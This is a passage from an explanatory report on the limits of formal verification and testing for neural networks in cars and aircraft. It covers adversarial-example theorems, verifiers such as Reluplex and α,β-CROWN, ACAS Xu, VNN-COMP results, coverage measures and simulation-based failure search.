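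More recent work has not closed this gap. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist in convolutional ReLU networks, a type common in image recognition, for any fixed depth and without restricting the width. But the proof assumes random weights, so it does not cover trained networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

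### The cost in data, accuracy and size

Other theorems show that even when a robust network can exist, training it can require much more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that each follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. With a suitable amount of noise, a single example is enough to build a classifier with 99% accuracy. If an attacker can shift every feature by a small fixed amount, any learning method needs roughly √d times as many examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 39,600 features, √d is about 200.

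The number of extra examples needed depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1, much like a black or white pixel, and rounding each disturbed feature back to +1 or −1 removes the need for extra examples.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where even unlimited data would not help. One feature matches the correct label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. The other features are very noisy, and each favours the correct label only slightly. If there are 10,000 of them, each centred 0.03 from zero on the side of the correct label with a standard deviation of 1, their average has the correct sign more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of these features by 0.06 towards the wrong label makes the average have the wrong sign more than 99% of the time.

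A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without this attack. A classifier has to rely on the fragile features to exceed 95% ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with 96% is at most 76% accurate. The theorem assumes that no robust feature is more than 95% reliable, so it applies to pedestrian detection only if no robust feature identifies pedestrians more reliably than that.

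Robustness may also require a larger network. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) concludes that a robust model needs many parameters as well as a lot of data. A 2021 theorem by Bubeck and Sellke shows that about n parameters are enough to fit n noisy examples in d dimensions, but fitting them smoothly, so that small changes in input cause only small changes in output, takes about n × d. The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out much like points on a high-dimensional sphere. Under that assumption, a million images with 39,600 values each would require about 40 billion parameters, compared with 250,000 in NVIDIA's early steering network. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the true requirement is probably much smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

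### Why robust classifiers may still exist

Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real image classes are well separated. If images with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by giving every input the label of the nearest image. An image changed by less than ε is still more than ε from any image with a different label, so its label stays the same.

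If real classes are separated in this way, the trade-off described by Tsipras and colleagues is not inevitable for those classes. But the argument only shows that a good classifier exists. A developer could not use the nearest-image rule in practice, because it needs every image that could occur and the developer has only a sample.

The two spheres show how large this gap can be. They are 0.3 apart, and checking whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre separates them perfectly. Gilmer and colleagues found that their ReLU network had not learned this rule from 50 million examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest number of examples, so the failure was due to the training method rather than the geometry.

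Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether errors on handwritten digits could be farther from the data. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, and the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but is 6.59 away on average. Geometry alone therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as they are in the trained network.

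Human vision is further evidence that robustness is possible, since people usually recognise a pedestrian even after slight changes to the pixels. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile features. That would fit a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it also suggests a driver can manage without those features.

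### Which limits apply to cars and aircraft

For ACAS Xu, the main limit is that the networks are difficult to verify. They have only five inputs, too few for the concentration argument to matter, and designers can generate as many correct examples as they want from the original table. A network's advisory still has to change somewhere, so some encounters will always be very close to others with a different advisory. This matters little where the table gives the two advisories nearly equal scores.

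A network that processes camera images can have far more ReLUs, and because verification is hard in the worst case, there is no reason to expect a fast method that works for all such networks. The theorems on adversarial examples are weaker evidence of a limit, because each assumes something about the data that nobody has established for road scenes. None of them proves that a robust pedestrian detector is impossible, but they make it unwise to assume that a highly accurate network is also robust.

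A network can also avoid some errors by declining to answer. Shafahi and colleagues note that their theorems do not apply if a classifier can answer "don't know", although an attacker could then try to cause that answer. In a car or aircraft, declining to answer is useful only if there is a safe fallback.

### Properties that nobody can write down

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to state because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels in the same way. If engineers had an exact and usable formula for a pedestrian, they could use it as the detector instead of the network. Without one, they cannot give a verifier the property they would most like to prove, that the network detects every pedestrian.

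Sälzer and Lange point out that linear inequalities cannot realistically express a medical property such as "the picture shows a bone with a hairline fracture". Allowing "or" and "not" in the specification keeps the problem in NP, but does not determine which pixels make up a fracture. Kwiatkowska and Zhang make a similar point about traffic signs, using a photograph of an unusual real sign in Alaska.

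Researchers therefore generally try to prove that a network is robust, safe or consistent, rather than that its output is correct, according to *Model checking deep neural networks* (Sbai, 2025). Consistency means that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. For robustness, a person labels a photograph and a verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image within ε of it.

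Such a proof relies on the person's label and on the assumption that no change smaller than ε could alter the correct answer. It covers only images close to that photograph, so it does not apply to a pedestrian in a different pose or on a different street. Robustness is also useless without accuracy, since a network that labels every image "pedestrian" is robust simply because it never changes its answer.

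Engineers can define the requirement that a car must not hit anyone in terms of the positions of the car and the people around it. To prove that a car that steers by camera meets this requirement, they would also need a mathematical description of how every possible street scene turns into pixels. This brings back the original problem, because the description would have to cover the appearance of every pedestrian.

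## What formal verification has proved about real networks

Researchers have proved narrow properties of networks that advise aircraft, classify photographs and steer simulated cars, but they cannot prove that a network detects every pedestrian. The main obstacle to verification is that each ReLU can be either on or off, which multiplies the cases a proof must cover.

### Splitting a network into cases

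A network with two ReLUs can compute the absolute value of its input x, as y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. If x is zero or positive, y equals x, and if x is negative, y equals −x. These cases cover every input, and y is at most 1 in both, so the true range of y is 0 to 1 and the limit of 1.5 holds.

An exact verifier does the same for hundreds of ReLUs. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. As Tran and Xiang describe, it represents every ReLU by a pair of variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out. It then searches for a counterexample:

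1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, ignoring the rule that links each ReLU's input to its output.
2. Look for a ReLU that breaks the rule, such as one with −2 going in and 3 coming out.
3. Change one of its variables to repair it, then restore the linear constraints.
4. If the same ReLU keeps breaking, split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.

If no ReLU needs repair, the values are a counterexample. If every case leads to a contradiction, the property holds.

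The cases form a tree that can double in size with each split, so a verifier has to rule out whole branches early. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) modified Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to record combinations of ReLU states that it has ruled out and reuse them for later questions about the same network. On 491 questions about a network meant to certify a spacecraft's docking manoeuvres, this cut the average time from 84 seconds to 44.

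Another experiment tested how much each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits could change before a small network, with two layers of 256 units, changed its answer. Marabou solved 185 of these cases within the time limit, up from 160. Exact answers can therefore be hard to get even for a network this small.

### Bounding the output

Bound propagation avoids many of these cases by passing a range of inputs through the layers. The simplest version uses intervals. In the example above, each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This upper bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5, because it adds two maximums that cannot occur together.

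The bounds become looser as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced part of a more precise calculation with intervals, the bounds changed by up to 6 in four-layer networks and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

A family of methods called CROWN keeps track of how the values depend on the input. Suppose a ReLU's input h can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show how two straight lines then enclose its output:

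αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to 1 for every x, so this method, called linear relaxation, proves the limit without splitting. In a deep network, CROWN works backwards from the output and combines the lines of all the layers into one weighted sum of the inputs. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts each ReLU's α to make the bound as tight as possible.

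Relaxation also loses information. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) twice, with separate units, and subtracts one result from the other. The true output is always 0, but at x = 0 the lines allow each ReLU to output anything from 0 to 0.5. One pair could then sum to 1 and the other to 0, so the best upper bound the relaxation can give is 1, whatever the values of α.

Salman and colleagues named this problem the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. Convex relaxation replaces a ReLU's bent graph with a triangle, the smallest region without dents that contains it. Salman's team used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to find the best bounds this approach can give when it treats each ReLU separately. The bounds were only slightly better than those from much faster methods, and a wide gap remained between the disturbances verifiers could prove harmless and those attackers could exploit.

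A verifier can get past the barrier by splitting the problem into parts. In the subtraction example, cutting the input range at zero leaves every ReLU either on or off in each half, and the bound becomes exactly 0. Branch and bound computes bounds and, if they are inconclusive, splits the input range or the state of a ReLU and tries again on each part. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, handles thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor (GPU) and can add constraints that link several ReLUs. The number of parts can still grow exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

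### What the ACAS Xu proofs established

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. Most of the properties held, including the property that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and approaching head-on. Reluplex also found an important counterexample, in which the aircraft is well separated vertically from the intruder and has just received a "weak left" advisory. The network should repeat that advisory or switch to "clear of conflict", but it does neither. Its output there differed from the original table, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown.

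Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of a property and a network. Three verifiers solved all 186, proving that the property held in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. One of the three, the French tool PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45.

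A counterexample is not necessarily dangerous. Many that Katz and colleagues found violate a rule that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Breaking that rule might cause an unnecessary turn but is unlikely to cause a collision.

None of the ten properties rules out a collision. Proving that the aircraft will not collide requires a model of its motion as well as the networks, and Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed such a model in 2022. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from collisions to find the encounters that could lead to them.

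Even under these favourable assumptions, the analysis found encounters in which the aircraft follows the networks' advisories and still collides. A network can therefore satisfy most of a sensible list of properties and still fail at its main task. The analysis did not cover the operational system, which uses tables instead of networks.

### Two aircraft networks from Boeing

ACAS Xu is a favourable case for verification because it has only five inputs. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, describes a study by Imperial College London and Boeing that included a much larger network. This network has about 100,000 units and classifies 255 × 255 pixel photographs as showing a vehicle, a person or something unfamiliar. Its overall error rate was about 30%.

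Their verifier, Venus, represents the on or off state of each ReLU as a whole-number variable and passes the problem to a commercial optimisation program. The team had to rewrite this step to handle the large network. They chose 20 photographs that the network classified correctly and asked whether changing each pixel value by up to ε could alter the classification. They limited Venus to two hours per question.

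| Largest change per pixel value (ε) | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The successful proofs cover extremely small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. A change of 0.001 is a quarter of that step, so none of the 26 proofs covers a different image that an 8-bit camera could record. At 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels, Venus completed no proofs and found counterexamples for half of the photographs. In one counterexample, the network classified a vehicle as something unfamiliar.

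The other network was far easier to verify. It has 256 ReLUs and eight inputs, which give the position, heading and speed of a landing aircraft and of another vehicle. It estimates the probability of a collision, and the aircraft abandons the landing if the estimate exceeds 0.75. Venus resolved each verification query in less than a second.

For 50 simulated situations that ended safely, verification proved that disturbing every input by up to 1.5 units would never make the network abandon the landing. For 50 that ended in a collision, the smallest disturbances, 0.05 units, could make the network miss the danger in two cases, and the largest could do so in five. The network was most sensitive to errors in the other vehicle's speed.

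Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that some of these changes in the network's answer may be correct. If the other vehicle is slower, for example, there may no longer be a collision. The proofs assume that the right answer never changes, but nobody had checked that assumption in this case.

### Steering in simulated fog and darkness

Ghalan and colleagues tried to choose disturbances that resemble real driving conditions. They trained four small end-to-end steering networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Two were for a highway and two for an urban road with tighter corners. On each road, one network learned from clear images only and the other from a mixture of clear, foggy, night and low-sun images. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. To get networks small enough to verify, the team trained a larger one and then trained the small ones to imitate it.

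The simulated car had one camera and drove at a constant 20 miles per hour, so the network controlled only the steering. The car could drift 2.19 feet from the centre of its lane before any part of it crossed the edge.

At each of a series of points along the road, which the team calls poses, they rendered a clear image and a degraded image from the same camera position. They then defined a blend:

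x(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear)

The strength s runs from 0 for the clear image to 1 for full fog, darkness or low sun. This leaves the verifier with one unknown number at each pose instead of thousands of unknown pixel values. The team verified each network in four steps:

1. Divide the range of s into 16 pieces at every pose.
2. Use CROWN to bound how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image.
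3. Average these deviations over the whole lap.
4. Compare the worst possible average with a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees, the steering error that would use up the 2.19 feet in 1.85 seconds.

A network counted as certified if the average stayed within the tolerance even when each pose could have a different strength. The urban road had 133 poses, so trying ten strengths at each would require 10^133 combinations. Computing the bounds for one network in one condition took a few minutes on a GPU.

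The team also drove each network for three laps in each condition. All four networks stayed in their lane in clear conditions, but the proof does not cover that case because it measures only changes from the clear image. The results for the other conditions follow.

| Road | Training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
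| Highway | Mixed | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Urban | Clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Urban | Mixed | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

Every highway verdict matched the driving, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the team chose the 1.85-second figure by looking at when cars left the lane on that highway. The verdicts stayed the same over a fairly wide range of values, though. The urban road is a better test because the team reused the figure there unchanged.

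In the urban results, the network trained only on clear images had an average steering error of 69% of the tolerance at full fog and 37% at full low sun, so it would have passed a check of only the full-strength images in both conditions. The error was worst at intermediate strengths, reaching 101% of the tolerance at 41% fog and 187% at 60% low sun.

The intermediate strengths do not explain why the car left its lane, although Ghalan and colleagues present them as the explanation. The car drove those laps at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. Small errors may have moved the car to positions where the camera saw images outside the verified set. The team has not yet tested the network's driving at the intermediate strengths, and a blend of a clear and a foggy image may not look like thinner fog.

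The network trained on mixed images, by contrast, stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the team could not certify it. Loose bounds were not to blame, because the team found particular strengths of fog and darkness, varying from pose to pose, that took the error beyond the tolerance, to 118% in fog and 121% at night. No single strength along the whole road did so. CARLA applies the same fog to the entire road, so no lap could include fog that varied this way. Real fog can be patchy, though it is unlikely to vary in the way that is worst for the network.

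Averaging over a lap can also hide problems, because a steering error to the left in one place can cancel an error to the right elsewhere. The team had first tried using the worst single image instead, but that rejected networks that drove well. The certified result for low sun on the urban road is not very reassuring, because the car's worst drift on those laps was 2.19 feet, the most allowed.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

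The best comparison of verifiers is the annual VNN-COMP competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won both years. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second in 2026.

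In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, though its results varied widely between problem sets. The participants had voted on which sets to include, so the overall rate does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a new network from industry.

| Network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
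| Wear prediction for aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG16, the largest network in the competition. Nobody proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are at least about 80 times smaller. The difficulty of verification depends less on the number of parameters than on how many ReLUs, or similar units, can change state within the set of inputs. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, which leaves most units fixed. The traffic-sign problems change every pixel by up to 15 brightness levels, and most of those networks were not robust.

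Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report that one network, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, classified 84% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove it correct and robust on 66% of the images when each pixel could change by about two brightness levels. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

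Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models to spread verification over two GPUs. One halved the memory needed on each GPU but produced looser bounds for deep networks. The other left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks, because each GPU stored only half the weights. Neither solves the memory problem for branch and bound, where most of the memory holds the adjustable slopes (α) of the ReLUs. These slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes for a network with 1.5 megabytes of weights.

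Current driving models are much larger than any network in the competition. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a driving model released for research in early 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, some 70 times as many as VGG16. It also uses transformers, which are still hard to verify even with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Even if a verifier could handle such a model, a proof about tiny changes to a few images would provide little information about its driving.

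### What a proof leaves out

The usual robustness proof covers all images within a fixed distance of an original photograph. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a small distance excludes images of the same scene at night, while one large enough to include them also includes images that no camera could produce. A counterexample among those may have no practical importance. Their blends of two images avoid some of this problem but cover only fog, darkness and low sun. They had to leave out rain because CARLA draws it partly at random, so two images cannot define it.

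Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a real network runs on hardware that rounds the result of every calculation. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit this difference to find altered images that a network misclassifies, even though an exact verifier has declared it robust to those alterations. The verifier PyRAT is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. If a car or aircraft uses a compressed version of the network or a different chip, engineers have to show that the proof still applies.

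Rounding also makes the competition hard to judge. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one verifier could prove a property, another could disprove it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require counterexamples to be exactly within the permitted set, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that one very close to the boundary may still be valid on one computer and not on another.

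Verifiers are complex programs and have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Another tool, nnenum, gave 58, α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none.

False proofs are harder to detect than false counterexamples, because the organisers can reject a false proof only if they already know the answer or another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the organisers cannot confirm them. They eventually want to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

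The largest remaining gap is between proofs about one image and proofs about a whole drive, which require a model of what the camera sees from every position. One set of problems in the competition uses a second neural network as this model. It generates a picture of a taxiway from an aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and passes the picture to a network that steers the aircraft. The verifier can then treat the pair as a single network with only four inputs. Each problem is to determine whether the steering stays close to a simpler formula that engineers can use to analyse the aircraft's motion, and nine tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover only the pictures that the generator can produce, so they apply to a real taxiway only if those pictures match what the aircraft's camera would see.

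## Experiments with test generation, coverage measures and simulation

When nobody can prove that a network is safe, engineers have to test it, and they need a way to choose the tests and decide when they have run enough. For ordinary software, aviation uses structural coverage to judge whether testing is sufficient. Some researchers have looked for an equivalent for neural networks since 2017, while others search directly for failures, often in simulation.

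### Coverage in ordinary software

A NASA tutorial for certification staff (2001) explains the coverage measures used in aviation. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement in the program at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision, such as "if A or B", to come out true in at least one test and false in another. Two tests achieve this, one with only A true and one with both false, but they would give the same results if the programmer had forgotten B. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) would catch this mistake because it requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. Adding a third test, with only B true, meets this requirement.

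Statement coverage applies to software at levels A to C, decision coverage to levels A and B, and MC/DC to level A alone. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2^n tests. For 36 inputs, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying every combination takes about 69 billion, which would take 22 years at 100 tests per second.

Engineers derive the tests from the requirements. NASA warns against writing them from the code, because such tests cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

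### Why these measures fail for networks

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, because the learned behaviour is in the weights, which the code reads as data. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, and the inputs exercised every line of code in every case.

MC/DC is no more useful for neural networks. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) points out that a neuron with a smooth activation function has no branches, so a single test satisfies MC/DC. A ReLU has a branch, but it is usually easy to find tests that switch each ReLU on and off, and they reveal little. Covering every combination of branches is intractable even for a small network.

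*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC to pairs of units in neighbouring layers. One version requires tests in which a change of sign in the first unit independently changes the sign of the second. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) objects that programmers give a condition in ordinary code its meaning, while engineers can only guess afterwards what a unit in a network means.

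### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the test inputs activate, instead of counting lines of code. A neuron counts as activated if its output, scaled to between 0 and 1, exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In three steering networks, ten random inputs exercised all the code but activated only 2.5–3.9% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75.

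The testing tool DeepXplore starts with an image on which several networks agree. It then changes the image step by step to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. The changes imitate different lighting, an obstruction or dirt on the lens. Nobody has to label the new images, because a disagreement means that at least one network is wrong. In one case, slightly darkening a road scene made a network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. From 2,000 starting images, DeepXplore found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each steering network. It cannot detect an error that all the networks share.

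Starting from 12 images, the tool also took only 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop to cover every neuron in a steering network outside the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate. Because high coverage is so easy to reach, it is a poor guide to when a car has had enough testing.

Later researchers proposed stricter measures.

| Measure | What the tests have to do |
|---|---|
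| Neuron coverage | Push each neuron's output above a threshold |
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of k sections of the range that a neuron's output had in training |
| Boundary coverage | Push each neuron's output above and below that range |
| Top-k coverage | Make each neuron one of the k most active in its layer |
| Surprise coverage | Include inputs with many different degrees of unlikeness to the training data |

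Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, built a tool that computes several of these measures and MC/DC, and applied it to networks including TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

DeepXplore's results gave reason to doubt the usefulness of coverage as a goal. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding coverage as a goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%. Pei and colleagues accepted the reduction because the images were more varied.

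Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, evaluated neuron coverage on eight networks, including two that steer a car. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images in total. They then measured how coverage correlated with the share of images that fooled the network, for each combination of network, method and threshold, using four thresholds.

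Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the outputs less varied. In one test with equal numbers of all ten digits, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to classify 45% of the images as an 8, a digit that activates many neurons anyway.

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, asked whether training a network on high-coverage tests improves it, as fixing bugs improves a program. They retrained eight image classifiers in ten steps, each time adding 250 images chosen to raise coverage. Coverage kept rising, but none of the 11 measures of robustness improved steadily, and nearly all the correlations between coverage and robustness were weak.

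They also compared DeepHunter, a tool guided by coverage, with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the slope of the network's loss and ignores coverage. On the three networks that read house numbers, 62–92% of DeepHunter's images fooled the network, compared with almost 100% of PGD's. DeepHunter's largest change to a pixel was more than 20 times as big as PGD's. DeepHunter did better on only one of the eight networks.

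These experiments measure success against deliberately altered images, which is not the same as finding the faults that matter on a road, but they do undermine the early evidence for coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage-guided tools found faults because they were also searching for adversarial examples, which are widespread. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reached some conclusions more favourable to coverage, so the measures may be useful, but nobody has shown that high coverage means a network is safe.

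### Newer measures

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), introduced in 2023, drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original two tests.

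NLC's developers avoided this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, the score is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled a standard set of photographs 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.4% below the highest. The last layer supplied more than 89% of the score for every network, so the other layers had little effect on it.

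The same doubts apply to transformers, which some driving models now use. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested old and new coverage measures on five transformer language models. Coverage was usually higher for more varied sets of tests. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, which suggests that the measures were responding to novelty rather than faults. Using coverage to guide the search increased the number of adversarial examples by less than 5%.

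### Searching for failures

For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues reviewed the literature and held workshops with Swedish car engineers. They concluded that the code reviews and coverage testing in the car safety standard ISO 26262 do not suit deep networks, and recommended testing whole systems in simulation instead.

Any automatic search for errors needs a way to recognise a wrong answer. DeepTest, a 2018 tool by Tian and colleagues, changes road images in ways that should hardly affect steering, such as adding slight blur or fog, and flags large differences in the steering angle. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes how DeepTest combines these changes in a greedy search for higher neuron coverage. DeepTest found thousands of errors in three networks from a public self-driving competition.

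Some of these errors may be false alarms. DeepTest also shifts and rotates images, but Bojarski and colleagues had used such images to teach their network to steer differently, back to the centre of the lane. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that many images from DeepTest and DeepXplore had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels.

Tests on single images can also miss errors that build up as a car moves. Haq and colleagues (2020) compared tests on stored images with tests in which the same network drove a simulated car. The simulated drives exposed many safety violations that the image tests missed.

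Adaptive stress testing searches whole sequences of events. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a prototype of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. A program controls everything in the simulation that would normally be random, such as the intruder's manoeuvres. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and favouring those that earn a higher score:

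1. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance and loses points according to how improbable it is.
2. If the run ends without a near-collision, it loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed.
3. It repeats this many times and concentrates on the choices that have scored best.

The penalty for each disturbance is based on the logarithm of its probability, so adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the most likely path to failure gets the best score. For example, three disturbances that each have a 1-in-10 chance (1 in 1,000 together) score better than one with a 1-in-100,000 chance. The search found a number of near-collisions for engineers to study, but it does not measure how often failures occur. ACAS X uses tables, but the search needs no access to the inside of the system, so it would work the same way on a neural network.

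### Simulating rare events

Engineers can estimate a failure rate by running random simulations and counting the failures, but this is slow when failures are rare. Suppose a car crashes only when the vehicle ahead brakes hard, which happens on 1 trip in 10,000. If 1 in 100 of those trips ends in a crash, the crash rate is one per million trips. Estimating this rate to within about 10% requires around 100 crashes, or 100 million simulated trips.

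Importance sampling makes the dangerous event more common in simulation, then corrects the estimated crash rate to account for this. If the vehicle ahead brakes hard on half of the simulated trips, 20,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Hard braking is now 5,000 times as common as in the traffic model, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is therefore 100 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 20,000, or one per million trips. Without importance sampling, it would take about 5,000 times as many trips to produce the same number of crashes.

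Real traffic is harder because a crash may depend on many vehicles making decisions over many seconds. Each altered decision needs its own correction, and multiplying hundreds of corrections makes the estimate unstable. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated vehicles to behave dangerously only at critical moments. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones, so the network learned from the small part of the data that affects safety. They then drove a real automated car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

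The estimate still depends on the traffic model. In the example above, suppose drivers really brake hard on 1 trip in 2,000. The true crash rate is then five per million, but the simulation gives one per million. More runs would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Mistakes about how events combine can be worse. If two events each happen on 1 trip in 1,000 and are independent, they coincide once in a million trips. If instead one in ten occurrences of the first event leads to the second, they coincide once in 10,000 trips, 100 times as often. A 100,000-fold speed-up therefore reduces the computation needed, but not the real traffic data needed to get these probabilities right.

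### How well simulators match reality

The simulator must also reproduce what the car senses and how it moves. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran the same driving networks on a small physical car and in a simulated version of it, with corrupted and adversarial images. Many, but not all, of the results carried over. Fremont and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated scenarios with a full-size car on a test track. Most scenarios that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but a sizeable minority of the unsafe ones were harmless there. Such comparisons are evidence of a simulator's accuracy only for the kinds of scenes they include.

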